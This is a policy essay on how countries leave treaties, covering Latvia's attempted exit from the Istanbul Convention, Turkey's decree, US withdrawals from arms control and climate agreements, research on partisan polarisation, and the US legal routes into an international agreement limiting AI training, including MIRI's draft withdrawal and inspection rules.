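President Edgars Rinkēvičs returned the law to parliament on 3 November. According to its press service (2025), the Saeima, Latvia's parliament, had held five committee meetings on the bill and heard evidence from seven ministries, the ombudsperson and civil society. Rinkēvičs thought this was not enough. In his letter (President of Latvia, *Likumprojektu grozījumi*), he argued that parliament had not properly assessed the government's position. Parliament had also asked ministers to draft a new law against domestic violence, then voted to leave the convention before the draft was due. He added that ratifying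 and leaving a treaty within one parliamentary term would make allies doubt Latvia's readiness to keep its obligations.

More than 60,000 people signed an appeal asking the president to block the exit. On 5 November, parliament sent the law back to committee and set 1 November 2026, after the next election, as the deadline for proposals. *Law to denounce Istanbul Convention* (2025) gives the vote as 53 to 18. The United List and the National Alliance, two opposition parties that had voted to leave six days earlier, supported the delay. The president's power was limited because he could not object again if parliament passed the same text. But it was enough to give members who had doubts about leaving, or about the reaction to it, a way to retreat without voting to stay.

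The dispute also damaged the coalition. OSW, a Warsaw research institute, predicted in *Latvia’s governing coalition is falling apart* (2025) that the partners would struggle to pass important laws until the election. Siliņa resigned in May 2026, although the immediate cause was a dispute over Ukrainian drones in Latvian airspace, according to Primorske novice's *V Latviji dosegli dogovor o vladni koaliciji* (2026). Andris Kulbergs of the United List replaced her. According to Latkovskis's *Iezīmējas Stambulas 2.0 kontūras* (2026), his first coalition agreed to leave ideologically sensitive questions alone, above all the exit from the convention.

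### After Latvia's 2026 election

The October 2026 election seemed to make exit more likely. The United List won 41 seats, according to Daily Baltic's *Latvia’s new Saeima sees sweeping turnover and a record faction* (2026). Latvia First won 17 and the National Alliance 10, so parties that had backed exit in 2025 held 68 of the 100 seats. The Greens and Farmers lost all their seats. Siliņa's party, which wanted to stay in the convention, fell to seven.

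The winners did not rush to use these votes. Four days after the election, Edgars Tavars, a United List minister, said it would be wiser to pause because a quick exit could have harmful international consequences, especially before the EU agreed its long-term budget (LA.LV's *AS norauj rokasbremzi Stambulas konvencijas jautājumā*). Kulbergs suggested a consultative referendum. A lawyer cited in Daily Baltic's *Next Saeima may shelve convention debate, but referendum needs constitutional change* (2026) said that this would require a constitutional amendment and that the new parliament could leave the matter off its agenda.

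On 17 November the United List and the National Alliance signed a coalition agreement. Daily Baltic's *Kulbergs coalition plans ministry reforms and a development fund* (2026) lists security, public finances and economic growth among the agreement's main priorities, but not the convention. The new parliament does not appear to have voted on the exit by early December.

The United List's change of tone suggests that parliament's consent to an exit depends on who is in government as well as on what members believe. A party in opposition can vote for an exit mainly to divide the coalition, but once in office it has to deal with the foreign governments and investors who object. The United List may also have learned from the protests, or may only be waiting for the EU budget. Latvia's partners cannot be sure why its tone changed, and a majority could still revive the law.

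### Turkey's exit by decree

Turkey left the Istanbul Convention in 2021 without a parliamentary vote, although its parliament had approved the convention in 2011 with no votes against. President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan ended Turkey's membership with a decree published overnight on 20 March, and the exit took effect on 1 July.

Erdoğan's party and its nationalist ally held a majority, so they might have won a vote to withdraw. But the Istanbul Convention divided his supporters. KADEM, a women's organisation that his daughter helps to lead, had publicly defended it in 2020. A parliamentary debate would have forced members of his party to choose a side and the government to defend its reasons before the decision was made.

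Thousands of people protested in Turkey too, but they had no upcoming vote to influence. Opponents of the exit went to court, and Turkey's highest administrative court upheld the decree in July 2022, a year after the country left. The contrast shows that a decree can remove much of the opportunity to reconsider an exit. It does not prove that a vote would have kept Turkey in the treaty, because the two countries differ in many other ways, including the power of their presidents.

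### Rules that can stop a majority

A governing majority could find a vote harder to win if the rules required a supermajority, a second vote after an election, or the consent of a second chamber. The next table applies the first two requirements to the votes above, without counting abstentions as votes cast. Members might have voted differently under different rules, so the results are only a rough guide.

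| Vote | Two-thirds of votes cast | Two-thirds of all members | Second vote after the next election |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain, EU | Passes | Passes | Probably passes in 2017 |
| Estonia, Finland, Lithuania and Poland, landmines | Passes | Passes | Exit waits until 2027 or 2028 |
| Latvia, landmines | Passes | Fails by one vote | Exit waits until late 2026 |
| Hungary, ICC | Passes | Passes with one vote to spare | Fails |
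| Latvia, Istanbul Convention | Fails | Fails | Undecided |

A two-thirds rule would have stopped Latvia's exit from the Istanbul Convention but not Hungary's exit from the ICC. Orbán's majority was large enough to amend the constitution, so it could have removed any rule that a two-thirds vote can change. The effect of a two-thirds rule also depends on how votes are counted. More than 80% of those who voted for or against Latvia's landmine exit supported it, but a rule requiring two-thirds of all 100 members would have blocked it because so many were absent.

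A supermajority requirement also needs constitutional protection. Britain's Fixed-term Parliaments Act of 2011 required two-thirds of the House of Commons to approve an early election. In October 2019 Boris Johnson's government failed to get that many votes, so it set an election date through a short act that needed only a simple majority. Parliament could bypass a British law requiring two-thirds consent to leave a treaty in the same way.

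Requiring a second vote after an election works better against a large majority, because the government has to win over the voters again. It would have kept Hungary in the ICC without the last-minute rush. But it would also have made the five eastern states wait between about 18 months and three and a half years to leave the landmine treaty, while they feared an attack. Few governments would accept such a delay in a security agreement, and one that felt trapped might lay mines in breach of the treaty.

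Finland's procedure for amending its constitution could be a compromise for treaty exits. Parliament normally has to approve an amendment twice, with an election in between and a two-thirds majority the second time. If five-sixths of those voting declare the amendment urgent, parliament can adopt it at once.

This rule would have let Estonia, Finland, Lithuania and Poland leave the landmine treaty immediately. Hungary's exit from the ICC won 78% of the votes cast, below the required 83%, so it would have had to wait for the election that brought Magyar to power. Latvia's exit from the landmine treaty, with 82.5%, would have narrowly missed the threshold. The rule distinguishes broad agreement from a government's own majority fairly well, but any threshold will produce close calls, and a small party could demand concessions for its votes in an emergency.

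Requiring a second chamber's consent is a weaker check than it seems unless that chamber is outside the government's control and can keep refusing. Britain's House of Lords, where the government had no majority, amended the 2017 bill twice. The Commons rejected both amendments and the Lords gave way. Even if the Lords had persisted, they could only have delayed the bill. Poland's governing coalition controlled both chambers in 2025, so the Senate was not a separate obstacle. In the Baltic states, Finland and Hungary, which have only one chamber, a president from another party or no party may be a more practical second check, though Latvia's president could only ask parliament to reconsider.

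All these rules let a minority keep a country in an agreement that most voters may have come to oppose. A government that expects this may refuse to join.

### Exits that never reach a vote

Cases like these make required votes look weaker than they are, because a case enters the table only after someone has proposed an exit, usually expecting to win. Suppose governments want to leave a treaty twenty times. In twelve cases they expect to lose and never introduce a bill, and in the other eight they introduce one and win. A researcher who counted votes would find that parliaments always consent, although the true chance of consent was 40%.

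Latvia is a rare public example of politicians choosing not to pursue an exit. Kulbergs's first coalition agreed to leave the question alone, so there was no vote to count. The decision became visible only because the earlier vote had made the convention famous. In most countries, a prime minister who drops the idea after talking privately with a coalition partner leaves no public record.

Many exits never reach a vote for reasons unrelated to parliament. Norway's government, for example, decided in 2025 to stay in the landmine treaty even though the country borders Russia. Counting Norway as a success for parliamentary control would be as misleading as ignoring exits that governments abandoned because they lacked the votes. To estimate the effect of requiring a parliamentary vote, researchers would need cabinet papers or interviews showing which exits ministers wanted and why they dropped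 them.

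## Cross-party agreement compared with formal legal protection

There are two common explanations for why some American commitments last for decades. One is that both parties want the agreement, so no president tries to leave. The other is that the law makes leaving hard, so a president who wants to leave cannot. A foreign partner who believes the first explanation will seek support from both parties, while one who believes the second will ask for a statute restricting withdrawal.

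The table sorts six agreements by whether the Senate formally approved them and whether both parties went on supporting them.

| | Approved by two-thirds of the Senate | Never sent to the Senate |
|---|---|---|
| Both parties kept supporting it | NATO, before its recent strains | Missile Technology Control Regime |
| The parties came to disagree, or always had | Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, UN climate convention | Paris Agreement |

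| Agreement | Senate vote | US participation |
|---|---|---|
| NATO | 82–13, July 1949 | August 1949 to the present |
| ABM Treaty | 88–2, August 1972 | October 1972 to June 2002 |
| Missile Technology Control Regime | None | April 1987 to the present |
| INF Treaty | 93–5, May 1988 | June 1988 to August 2019 |
| UN climate convention | Unanimous, October 1992 | March 1994 to February 2027, when the exit is due |
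| Paris Agreement | None | November 2016 to November 2020; February 2021 to January 2026 |

Both agreements that kept cross-party support survive, and the four that lacked it have ended for the United States or soon will. Senate approval is a worse guide to survival, since three of the four approved treaties failed. But those three lasted about thirty years each, while the United States has stayed in the Paris Agreement for four or five years at a time.

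Six selected cases are weak evidence, and treating an exit as proof that support had collapsed would make the argument circular. A more important limitation is that the table compares political support with formal approval at entry. A Senate vote is a hurdle to joining a treaty, and until 2023 no American statute barred a president from withdrawing from one unilaterally. The cases therefore provide little evidence of what a real barrier to exit would do.

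### Three treaties that presidents left alone

The ABM Treaty restricted American and Soviet defences against ballistic missiles, on the theory that neither side would strike first if it could not defend itself against retaliation. Republican support for the treaty weakened after President Reagan proposed a national missile shield in 1983. In March 1999 the Senate voted 97–3 to make it national policy to deploy a nationwide defence, which the treaty prohibited, as soon as the technology allowed. Many Democrats who voted for the bill still hoped to amend the treaty rather than leave it.

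President George W. Bush gave notice of withdrawal from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in December 2001. According to *Can a President Unilaterally Withdraw—and Rejoin—the UN Climate Treaty?* (Nevitt and Patel, 2026), only a few members of Congress objected, and a federal court dismissed a lawsuit by one of them, Dennis Kucinich, as a political question. If Bush had needed Congress's consent, the result would have been hard to predict. Democrats narrowly controlled the Senate, but few of them wanted a fight over missile defence three months after the September 11 attacks.

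The INF Treaty banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. The Obama administration accused Russia in 2014 of testing a forbidden missile, and President Trump gave notice of withdrawal in February 2019. Leading Democrats opposed withdrawal, but the two parties largely agreed that Russia was cheating. The withdrawal is a poor test of American reliability because Russia had already stopped complying with the treaty.

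The climate convention, which the Senate approved without a dissenting vote in October 1992, is a more revealing case. Mitch McConnell, later the Republican leader, called it an important treaty and praised President George H. W. Bush's commitment to cost-effective policies that would preserve jobs (Congressional Record, *Framework Convention on Climate Change* (1992)). The convention set no binding limit on American emissions. When negotiators began drafting one, the Senate debated a resolution on the conditions for signing any such agreement (Congressional Record (1997)) and passed it 95–0. The resolution opposed any deal that exempted developing countries or would seriously harm the American economy. The unanimous support of 1992 therefore covered the framework but did not extend to binding limits on those terms.

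On 7 January 2026 Trump ordered withdrawal from more than sixty international bodies and agreements, including the convention. Just Security pointed out that the order described withdrawal only as ending participation or funding, and the government did not give formal notice until 27 February. The exit takes effect one year after the notice, according to the United Nations' *Depositary Notification* (2026). No other country has left the convention.

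Democrats won control of Congress in the November 2026 midterms (Gelles and Friedman 2026, *The U.S. Quit Global Climate Talks*). The new Congress will meet about eight weeks before the U.S. exit from the climate convention takes effect, but no rule requires its consent, and Trump could veto any bill to stop the exit. A consent rule would have protected the climate convention much more than the ABM Treaty. If Trump had needed an act of Congress in early 2026, his party's 53 senators would have been seven short of the sixty needed to end a filibuster, and few if any Democrats would have joined them.

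### Paris, and how easy exit makes return easy

In the United States, the Paris Agreement had neither cross-party support nor formal legal protection. President Obama joined in 2016 on his own authority, and each later change in US membership followed a change of party in the White House. Trump's first exit took effect on 4 November 2020. Joe Biden deposited a new acceptance on his first day in office, and the United States rejoined on 19 February 2021. The second exit took effect on 27 January 2026 (Harvard EELP). It took only a year because the agreement's three-year ban on giving notice had already expired.

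In his first term, Trump left the Paris Agreement but stayed in the UN climate convention, although leaving the convention would have been faster. Perhaps the Senate's approval gave the convention a standing that Paris lacked. But the convention also required much less, so there was less reason to leave it. The comparison therefore can't isolate the effect of Senate approval, even though both agreements cover the same subject.

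A Senate vote may do more to help a country return than to keep it from leaving. Jean Galbraith's theory is that a president can rejoin a treaty without a new Senate vote. Nevitt and Patel conclude that this applies to the convention, because nothing in the 1992 approval limits it to one uninterrupted membership. Rejoining the convention takes 90 days and rejoining Paris another 30, so a president who took office in January 2029 could restore both memberships within about four months. Representative Yassamin Ansari told the UN climate summit in November that the midterms were a chance to start preparing for a return to Paris, though she expected that broader American leadership would require a Democratic president (EconoTimes' *U.S. Democrats Press for Paris Agreement Return at COP31* (2026)).

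Legal entrenchment protects whatever policy is current, including staying out of an agreement once a country has left it. Opponents of climate agreements have also sought this protection. A Senate bill introduced in January 2026 would require the Senate's consent to enter or re-enter any climate agreement (CongressDocket's *No Climate Treaties Act of 2026* (2026)). It has not advanced beyond committee.

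### Support without a barrier to exit

The Missile Technology Control Regime shows that political support can sustain a nonbinding commitment. Seven governments, including the United States, set it up in 1987 to slow the spread of missiles that could deliver nuclear weapons. Its members, now 35, agree on export guidelines and apply them through their own laws. The strictest guidelines cover missiles and drones able to carry 500 kilograms for 300 kilometres. The regime has no treaty to ratify and no penalty for breaking the guidelines, yet every US president since Reagan has kept the country in it.

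Two facts weaken this case as evidence that cross-party agreement protects a commitment better than law does. Congress backed the regime in 1990 with a statute that punishes foreign companies for trading in such missiles, so some of the policy has legal force. The regime also mostly restrains sales that American officials would dislike anyway. When it kept American manufacturers out of a growing market for large drones, the first Trump administration tried and failed to persuade the other members to change the rules, then announced in 2020 that it would treat slower drones under the looser guidelines. Support for membership survived, but the United States had loosened the restrictions it applied to its own sales.

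NATO had Senate approval and cross-party support from the beginning. In 1949 most Republican senators voted for a treaty negotiated by a Democratic president, and in 2022 the Senate approved Finland and Sweden as new members by 95 votes to 1, according to the McCain Institute. Until the 2023 law, however, the alliance had no more legal protection against a presidential exit than the ABM Treaty had. Its survival over those seventy-four years is therefore evidence that political support, or the interests behind it, can protect a commitment, but not that a legal barrier can.

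### How polarisation changes commitments

Polarisation, the growing distance between parties, threatens any commitment that rests on agreement between them. According to the Niskanen Center's summary of *The Perils of Polarization for U.S. Foreign Policy*, a 2017 article by the political scientist Kenneth Schultz, polarisation makes it harder for a country to win support for risky steps such as treaties, learn from its failures and keep foreign powers out of its politics, and it also makes commitments harder to make because policy can swing sharply when a new party takes office. A former diplomat writing for the Carnegie Endowment in 2020 complained that "commitments expire at the end of each administration".

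Polarisation deprives an agreement of political support and formal approval at the same time, which is one reason the effects of cross-party agreement and formal legal protection are so hard to separate. Rachel Myrick, a political scientist at Duke University, argues that presidents who cannot win a supermajority turn to executive agreements and political pledges, which are easier to leave. President Obama sent the Senate only 38 treaties in eight years, and it approved 15 of them while he was in office, according to Just Security's *The Death of Article II Treaties?*.

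Myrick's 2025 book *Polarization and International Politics* starts from three advantages that scholars have credited to democracies, namely stable policy, credible signals to adversaries and reliable commitments to allies (Myrick 2026, in *Five Questions on Polarization and International Politics*). All three depend on voters and legislatures holding leaders to account. Before the 2024 election, Myrick asked 4,000 Americans to react to imagined crises with an adversary. Half read that Kamala Harris was president and half that Donald Trump was. Respondents tended to approve of a response from their own party's president and disapprove of the same response from the other party's.

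This finding counts against relying on law instead of consensus, because voters who judge an action by the president's party are less likely to punish a president of their own party for ignoring a statute. In the exit-risk model, polarisation would then raise e, the chance of bypass, as well as p, the chance that a president wants to leave. But the experiment was about crises, and nobody has shown that the effect is as large for an unlawful treaty exit.

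### What British respondents thought

Foreigners also notice the division. *The reputational consequences of polarization for American foreign policy* (Myrick 2022) reports an October 2018 survey of about 2,000 British adults. One group read that Republicans and Democrats increasingly disagree about policy, another read that Americans increasingly dislike members of the other party, and a control group read neither. All respondents then rated six statements about the United States on a seven-point scale.

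| Statement (scored so that higher is more favourable) | Control group's average | Change after reading about policy disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| The US would come to Britain's aid | 4.7 | −0.13 |
| The US no longer keeps its commitments | 3.2 | −0.03 |
| Britain should join future agreements with the US | 4.3 | −0.18* |
| The US will not be a reliable future partner | 3.8 | −0.22* |
| The US can be trusted to do what is right | 3.3 | −0.20* |
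| Britain should not look to the US for leadership | 3.1 | −0.17 |

*Statistically significant at the 5% level.

Reading about policy disagreement made people about 7 percentage points more likely to doubt that the United States would be a reliable partner. Reading about personal dislike had no significant effect on any statement. Myrick concludes that allies' concern is uncertainty about future policy, and that polarisation harms new partnerships more than existing commitments.

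The evidence for a difference between new and existing commitments is weak. The estimated effect on expecting American aid is −0.13, with a 95% confidence interval from about −0.31 to 0.04, and the effect on future agreements is −0.18, with an interval from about −0.35 to −0.01. These intervals largely overlap, so the experiment cannot establish that belief in existing commitments is unaffected. The effects are also small, and the wording was a mild reminder of something many respondents already knew. A profile of Myrick's project in *Featured Graduate Student Research* describes a second experiment on 150 members of the British parliament, but the published article covers only the public and leaves the views of officials an open question.

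Later work suggests the same. A draft by Webley-Brown and Sukin (2025) uses an experiment in several countries to test whether people's faith in American nuclear protection depends on the president's party, polarisation or divided government. Polarisation among the American public lowered trust whichever party held power, according to the Peace Research Center Prague's *New cross-national survey data*. If that is right, electing a friendlier president will not fully restore a partner's confidence. Adversaries may respond less than allies do. *Domestic Polarization and International Rivalry* (Myrick and Wang, 2024) found no robust evidence that polarisation makes rivals more aggressive towards the United States.

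None of these studies varied the legal rules on exit, so they do not show whether a statute would reassure a treaty partner worried about division between the political parties.

### Has agreement really collapsed?

Friedman (2024) argues that the decline of cross-party agreement is largely a myth, because most Democrats and Republicans still support the principles that Presidents Truman and Eisenhower followed: military superiority, defence of allies, trade, and cooperation through international institutions. In his view, controversy has grown because presidents now pursue aims that never had both parties' support, such as changing foreign governments and cutting emissions. Agreement was limited even in the supposed golden age of bipartisanship. In 1953, sixty-four senators sponsored a constitutional amendment that would have voided international agreements unless Congress approved them.

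Other scholars read the same kinds of evidence (opinion surveys, congressional votes and party platforms) differently. According to the US-based Social Science Research Council, many but not all studies find that rising polarisation has spread to foreign policy debates. Myrick sees partisan conflict spreading to subjects such as tariffs and climate security, but adds that foreign policy still divides American parties much less than it divides parties in democracies such as South Korea and Israel.

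Friedman's account fits the climate convention well, since the two parties never agreed to pay for large emission cuts. It also implies that an AI agreement with China could start out more like the ABM Treaty than like NATO, because limits negotiated with a rival have never belonged to the stable core. Truman and Eisenhower concluded no significant arms control agreements because they did not trust Moscow to keep them. Myrick finds that investment in technological competition is one of the subjects on which both parties still agree.

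Even a real consensus between the parties may not protect a treaty, because a president can end one without either party's agreement. Friedman identified this weakness before the 2024 election, when he wrote that Trump might renounce NATO. He added that this would reflect one man's beliefs, since both chambers had passed unanimous resolutions supporting the alliance. Broad support in Congress protects an agreement only if the president shares it, fears the political consequences of leaving, or must ask permission to leave.

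### What a two-thirds vote records

A two-thirds vote at entry shows foreign governments what senators thought of one text on one day, under a particular president. Senators' views, the text and the president can all change. Only two of the senators serving in October 1992, Mitch McConnell and Chuck Grassley, were still in the Senate when Trump announced the exit from the climate convention.

It also matters who was president when the Senate voted. Republican presidents signed the ABM Treaty, the INF Treaty and the climate convention, and later left all three. Democrats generally liked such agreements, while some Republicans may have voted for them mainly out of loyalty to Nixon, Reagan or Bush. If so, the nearly unanimous votes overstated Republican commitment to the treaties. A foreign partner would learn more from how the party more likely to leave a treaty votes when the other party holds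 the presidency. NATO won Republican support under Democratic presidents in 1949 and again in 2022.

### When a legal barrier would matter

Cross-party consensus can disappear after one election or under one unusual leader, whereas a statute remains in force until Congress repeals it. But Congress rarely passes such a statute unless both parties already support the agreement. The 2023 law on leaving NATO had sponsors from both parties, so if the United States is still a member in 2035, either the law or the support that produced it could be the reason.

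The exit-risk model helps show when the law would make a difference. The numbers below are assumptions, including a 20% chance of bypass.

| Who wants to stay | Chance the president wants to leave in a year | Chance Congress consents | Yearly exit risk without a consent rule | Yearly exit risk with one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both parties and the president | 1% | 10% | 1% | 0.3% |
| Both parties, but not the president | 30% | 10% | 30% | 8.4% |
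| One party | 15% | 30% | 15% | 6.6% |
| Neither party | 50% | 90% | 50% | 46% |

A law restricting exit matters most when the parties are divided or the president disagrees with both. It is nearly redundant when everyone wants to stay, and it barely slows exit when both parties want to leave. The parties are divided over the climate convention in 2026, and NATO under Trump may be a case of a president at odds with much of his own party. Polarisation therefore strengthens the case for a legal barrier while making one harder to pass. It may also make a barrier easier to ignore. If partisan loyalty raised the chance of bypass to 60%, the risk of exit with only one party in favour would rise from 6.6% to 10.8%.

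### Telling the explanations apart

To separate the effects of political support and legal protection, researchers need agreements that lost support but kept protection, and agreements that kept support without protection. The United States offers few of the first kind. The Treaty on Open Skies comes close, because many Republicans had turned against it by 2020 while a statute still required a delay before withdrawal. The administration ignored the statute. American policy towards Cuba is stronger evidence that legal protection works, although no treaty is involved. Congress wrote the trade embargo into statute in 1996. President Obama restored diplomatic relations in 2015 and asked Congress to lift the embargo. He loosened parts of it by regulation, but the embargo outlasted his presidency.

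NATO before 2023 and the missile regime had cross-party support but no legal barrier to exit. Both survived, which suggests that a legal barrier is unnecessary when support is broad and the president goes along. Neither case can show whether a legal barrier is enough when support is gone. NATO may provide that evidence if Republican support falls while the 2023 law stays in force.

A stronger test would compare countries with different exit rules. Suppose that when a major party turns against a treaty, the yearly chance of exit rises from 1% to 10% where the executive can withdraw on its own, but only from 1% to 4% where parliament must consent. The six-point difference would be evidence that the rule matters, because if political support were the whole explanation, the risk would rise equally in both groups. Researchers would have to measure support before the exit, from party platforms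 or earlier votes, to avoid inferring the loss of support from the exit itself.

Researchers would also need exit rules that do not just reflect how strongly a country supports its treaties. Older rules may meet this need, since Cope and colleagues found that countries' rules on treaties come mostly from legal tradition and colonial inheritance. If a parliament inherited its say over withdrawal a century ago, agreement among today's parties cannot be the reason it has that say. Researchers could therefore use its record to separate the effect of the law from the effect of the consensus that usually produces it.

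## How the United States could join an AI agreement, and how hard each form is to leave

In late 2026 the United States had a few understandings about AI with China, its main rival in the field, but no binding agreement that limited either country's AI development. A president could drop those understandings without asking Congress. An agreement to limit AI could take any of four legal forms in the United States, which differ in how many votes they need and how easily a later president could leave.

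### What existed in late 2026

Presidents Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing in May 2026 to begin official talks on AI. Their governments had held such talks only once before, in Geneva in May 2024. *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (Xiao, 2026) calls the gap of more than two years remarkable, given the pace of AI development. After a summit in Washington in September, the two governments announced a regular dialogue and a channel for alerting each other to AI incidents. *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (CBS News, 2026) reported no major breakthroughs, although analysts thought the new working groups could keep disputes from escalating.

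Each government published its own statement. The White House used the term "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI, and said that both sides had agreed to use it. The Chinese statement, quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), still used "AI". Both statements describe plans and do not appear to create legal duties. In *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, Berkowitz (2026) writes that it is unclear which incidents would justify using the channel, or what each side would tell the other.

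Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed to keep humans involved in any major military action that uses AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Neither side has explained how this will work (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026). On the day of the meeting, Trump told Asia-Pacific leaders that the United States opposed "any form of robust regulation" of AI (Prokerala, *Trump opposes AI curbs at APEC, acknowledges risks*, 2026).

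| Arrangement | Does it bind the United States? | Who in Washington could end it |
|---|---|---|
| Dialogue and incident channel with China | Apparently not | The president, or officials who stop taking part |
| Understanding on humans and military AI | Apparently not | The president |
| Council of Europe convention on AI | Not without ratification | The president could disown the signature |

Arrangements like the first two can end without anyone deciding to leave. The Geneva channel did not continue after the change of administration in 2025, according to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*. Its replacement could be just as fragile, because it depends heavily on a few people. Bessent was due to lead the American side of the first talks (Washington Examiner, *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September*). Trump told Xi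 in Shenzhen that they would never have a problem "as long as you and I are in charge" (Ng 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*).

The Council of Europe's convention is a binding treaty, but it does not limit how capable AI systems may become. It requires members to make sure that public authorities' use of AI respects human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and it exempts national security. China did not take part in negotiating it. The United States signed it in September 2024, under President Biden, and does not appear to have ratified it. Signing alone creates at most a duty not to undermine the treaty's purpose, and a president can end that duty by announcing that the country does not intend to join, as the Bush administration did with the International Criminal Court's founding treaty in 2002.

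### Why partners need warning as well as duration

A state that leaves an agreement limiting AI development could gain a lead within months, and its former partners might never catch up. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) estimates that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If the gap is that small, a head start of a few months could decide which country leads.

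Suppose both countries have stopped their largest training runs, and each would need nine months to reassemble its research teams and bring its data centres back into use. If one country gives twelve months' notice and keeps to the limits until the notice expires, the other has time to prepare. If the other gets only three months' warning, it will start six months late, which is as long as the lead in the estimate above. A partner should therefore ask how much warning it would get as well as how long the agreement is likely to last.

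Requiring a vote in Congress to leave an agreement would provide some warning, because bills, hearings and debates are public, whereas a president can send a withdrawal notice overnight. But the warning can also weaken an agreement that survives the vote. If China saw Congress debating an exit, it might quietly begin its own preparations and might not stop if the vote failed.

### What the 2025 draft requires of a state that leaves

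Scher and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American research group that believes superintelligent AI built with current methods would probably cause human extinction. Their draft would ban training runs of more than 10^24 floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps) and require approval and monitoring for runs above 10^22. States would have to move any chip cluster more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s into monitored facilities. An Executive Council, initially made up of the United States and China, would govern the agreement by consensus.

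The agreement would have no end date. A member could withdraw if it decided that extraordinary events related to the agreement had put its "supreme interests" at risk. Arms control treaties often use this wording, which leaves the judgement to the departing state. The member would have to give 12 months' notice, compared with 90 days under the Chemical Weapons Convention.

The draft is much stricter about what happens during those 12 months. The departing state would have to help the other members confirm that it could not build dangerous AI after leaving. It would also have to hand its large chip clusters and equipment for making advanced chips to a council-approved custodian, or make them permanently unusable. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that these duties go beyond anything they readily found in earlier withdrawal clauses.

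A state that tried to build superintelligence could face what the draft calls protective actions even after leaving the agreement. These include cyberattacks on AI projects, the seizure of chips and, as a last resort, military strikes. As a precedent, the draft cites the UN Security Council's sanctions on North Korea after that country left the Non-Proliferation Treaty. But the United States and China can each veto such sanctions, so the precedent is of little use if either of them leaves.

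These rules make lawful withdrawal nearly useless to a government that wants to race ahead, since it would have to give up its chips first. Such a government would be more likely to give notice and keep the chips, or to cheat while remaining a member. Requiring Congress to approve a withdrawal notice would not prevent either breach. As a physical safeguard, the draft suggests that the United States and China install switches that would let each permanently disable the other's monitored chips. This would make the rules harder to bypass, but would also expose each country to sabotage or error by its rival.

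The disposal duty would also be hard to carry out under American law. Private companies own most of the country's AI chips, and the Constitution requires the government to compensate owners when it takes their property. A president could give notice without Congress, but would probably need legislation and a great deal of money to carry out the duties that follow.

### "Treaty" or "agreement"

Scher and colleagues call their proposal an agreement, while MIRI's 2026 *Summary* also calls it a treaty. The name makes no difference internationally, because under the Vienna Convention a written agreement between states is a treaty if international law governs it.

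In American debate, however, "treaty" suggests the Article II procedure, which requires a two-thirds vote in the Senate. Supporters who use the word may lead people to assume that the proposal needs 67 votes, when Congress could approve it by ordinary legislation. But if they avoid the word, they may seem to want to bypass the Senate. The draft lets each country decide how to approve it, so negotiators could still choose among the American procedures whether or not they call it a treaty.

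### Four routes into an agreement

The table applies the four American forms to an agreement that limits AI training. The speeds are rough estimates.

| Form | Votes needed | Likely speed | Who could end it | What a partner should infer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Article II treaty | 67 senators if all vote, and usually both houses for a statute | A year or more | The president, unless a statute forbids it | Both parties support it now |
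| Congressional-executive agreement | The House and usually 60 senators | Several months to a few years | Probably the president, unless the statute forbids it | Congress supports it and has supplied the laws to carry it out |
| Sole executive agreement | None | Weeks | The president | This president intends to comply |
| Nonbinding commitment | None | Days or weeks | The president or other officials | The policy suits the current leaders |

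An Article II treaty would send the strongest signal at the start. New START, a nuclear arms treaty with Russia, took more than eight months to go from signature to Senate approval in 2010, and it passed by 71 votes to 26. An AI treaty would probably take longer, since limits on training affect some of the country's largest companies. After the Senate approved it, both houses would still have to pass a bill to put it into effect, because the draft requires each member to create or empower a domestic agency and to pass whatever laws it needs to punish forbidden research.

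This requirement strengthens the case for a congressional-executive agreement. If the House and 60 senators must pass a statute anyway, the same statute could approve the agreement and restrict withdrawal. Congress used ordinary legislation for arms control in 1972, when it took about four months to approve a five-year freeze on American and Soviet missile launchers by joint resolution. But senators who oppose the agreement could accuse the president of evading the two-thirds rule, and their party might feel less bound by the result.

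Even so, a partner might prefer a congressional-executive agreement with 61 votes and a clear ban on unilateral exit to a treaty with 80 votes and no such ban, because the ban would provide more legal protection.

A president could conclude a sole executive agreement much faster, which might matter after a serious AI accident. But the president cannot create new criminal penalties or a licensing system alone. A federal arms control law also requires a treaty or further legislation for any action that would oblige the country to limit its armaments in a militarily significant way. If that law covered military AI, a sole executive agreement could limit only civilian companies, and only as far as existing statutes allowed.

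Nonbinding commitments suit tasks such as running the incident channel. Neither side gives up much by answering a call, so each loses little if the other stops. Nonbinding commitments are a poor basis for surrendering chips or closing a research programme.

### The statute behind the agreement

A statute for an agreement like MIRI's would start by requiring companies to get a license for any training run above the lower threshold. The licensing agency would have no power to approve a run above the upper threshold, and this ban should also cover government laboratories.

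The agency would also need to know where the chips are. Sellers would report each transfer of advanced chips, and owners of clusters larger than 16 H100s would register them. A cluster of 16 H100s was worth about $500,000 in 2025 and, by MIRI's estimate, matches that of a well-funded university laboratory. The register would therefore cover far more than the few companies that build the most powerful models. Data-centre operators would have to report how they use their chips, since the same hardware can train a new model or run an existing one.

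Inspections would raise harder legal questions. Under the draft, a country must admit inspectors within 24 hours when the council calls for a challenge inspection, with at most 20 a year in each country. American law would need a fast procedure for obtaining warrants when a site's owner refuses entry. The council can order an inspection only by consensus, so the United States and China could each block inspections of their own sites, which affects trust on both sides. Congress could limit the American power to block inspections by listing the few grounds on which the president's representative may refuse one.

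The statute would have to fund inspectors, secure facilities and compensation for chip owners. It should also protect whistleblowers, whom Scher and colleagues consider an important source of evidence about secret projects. Their draft would cancel any confidentiality contract that stopped an employee from reporting a violation, and an American court would be more likely to cancel such a contract if Congress had ordered it.

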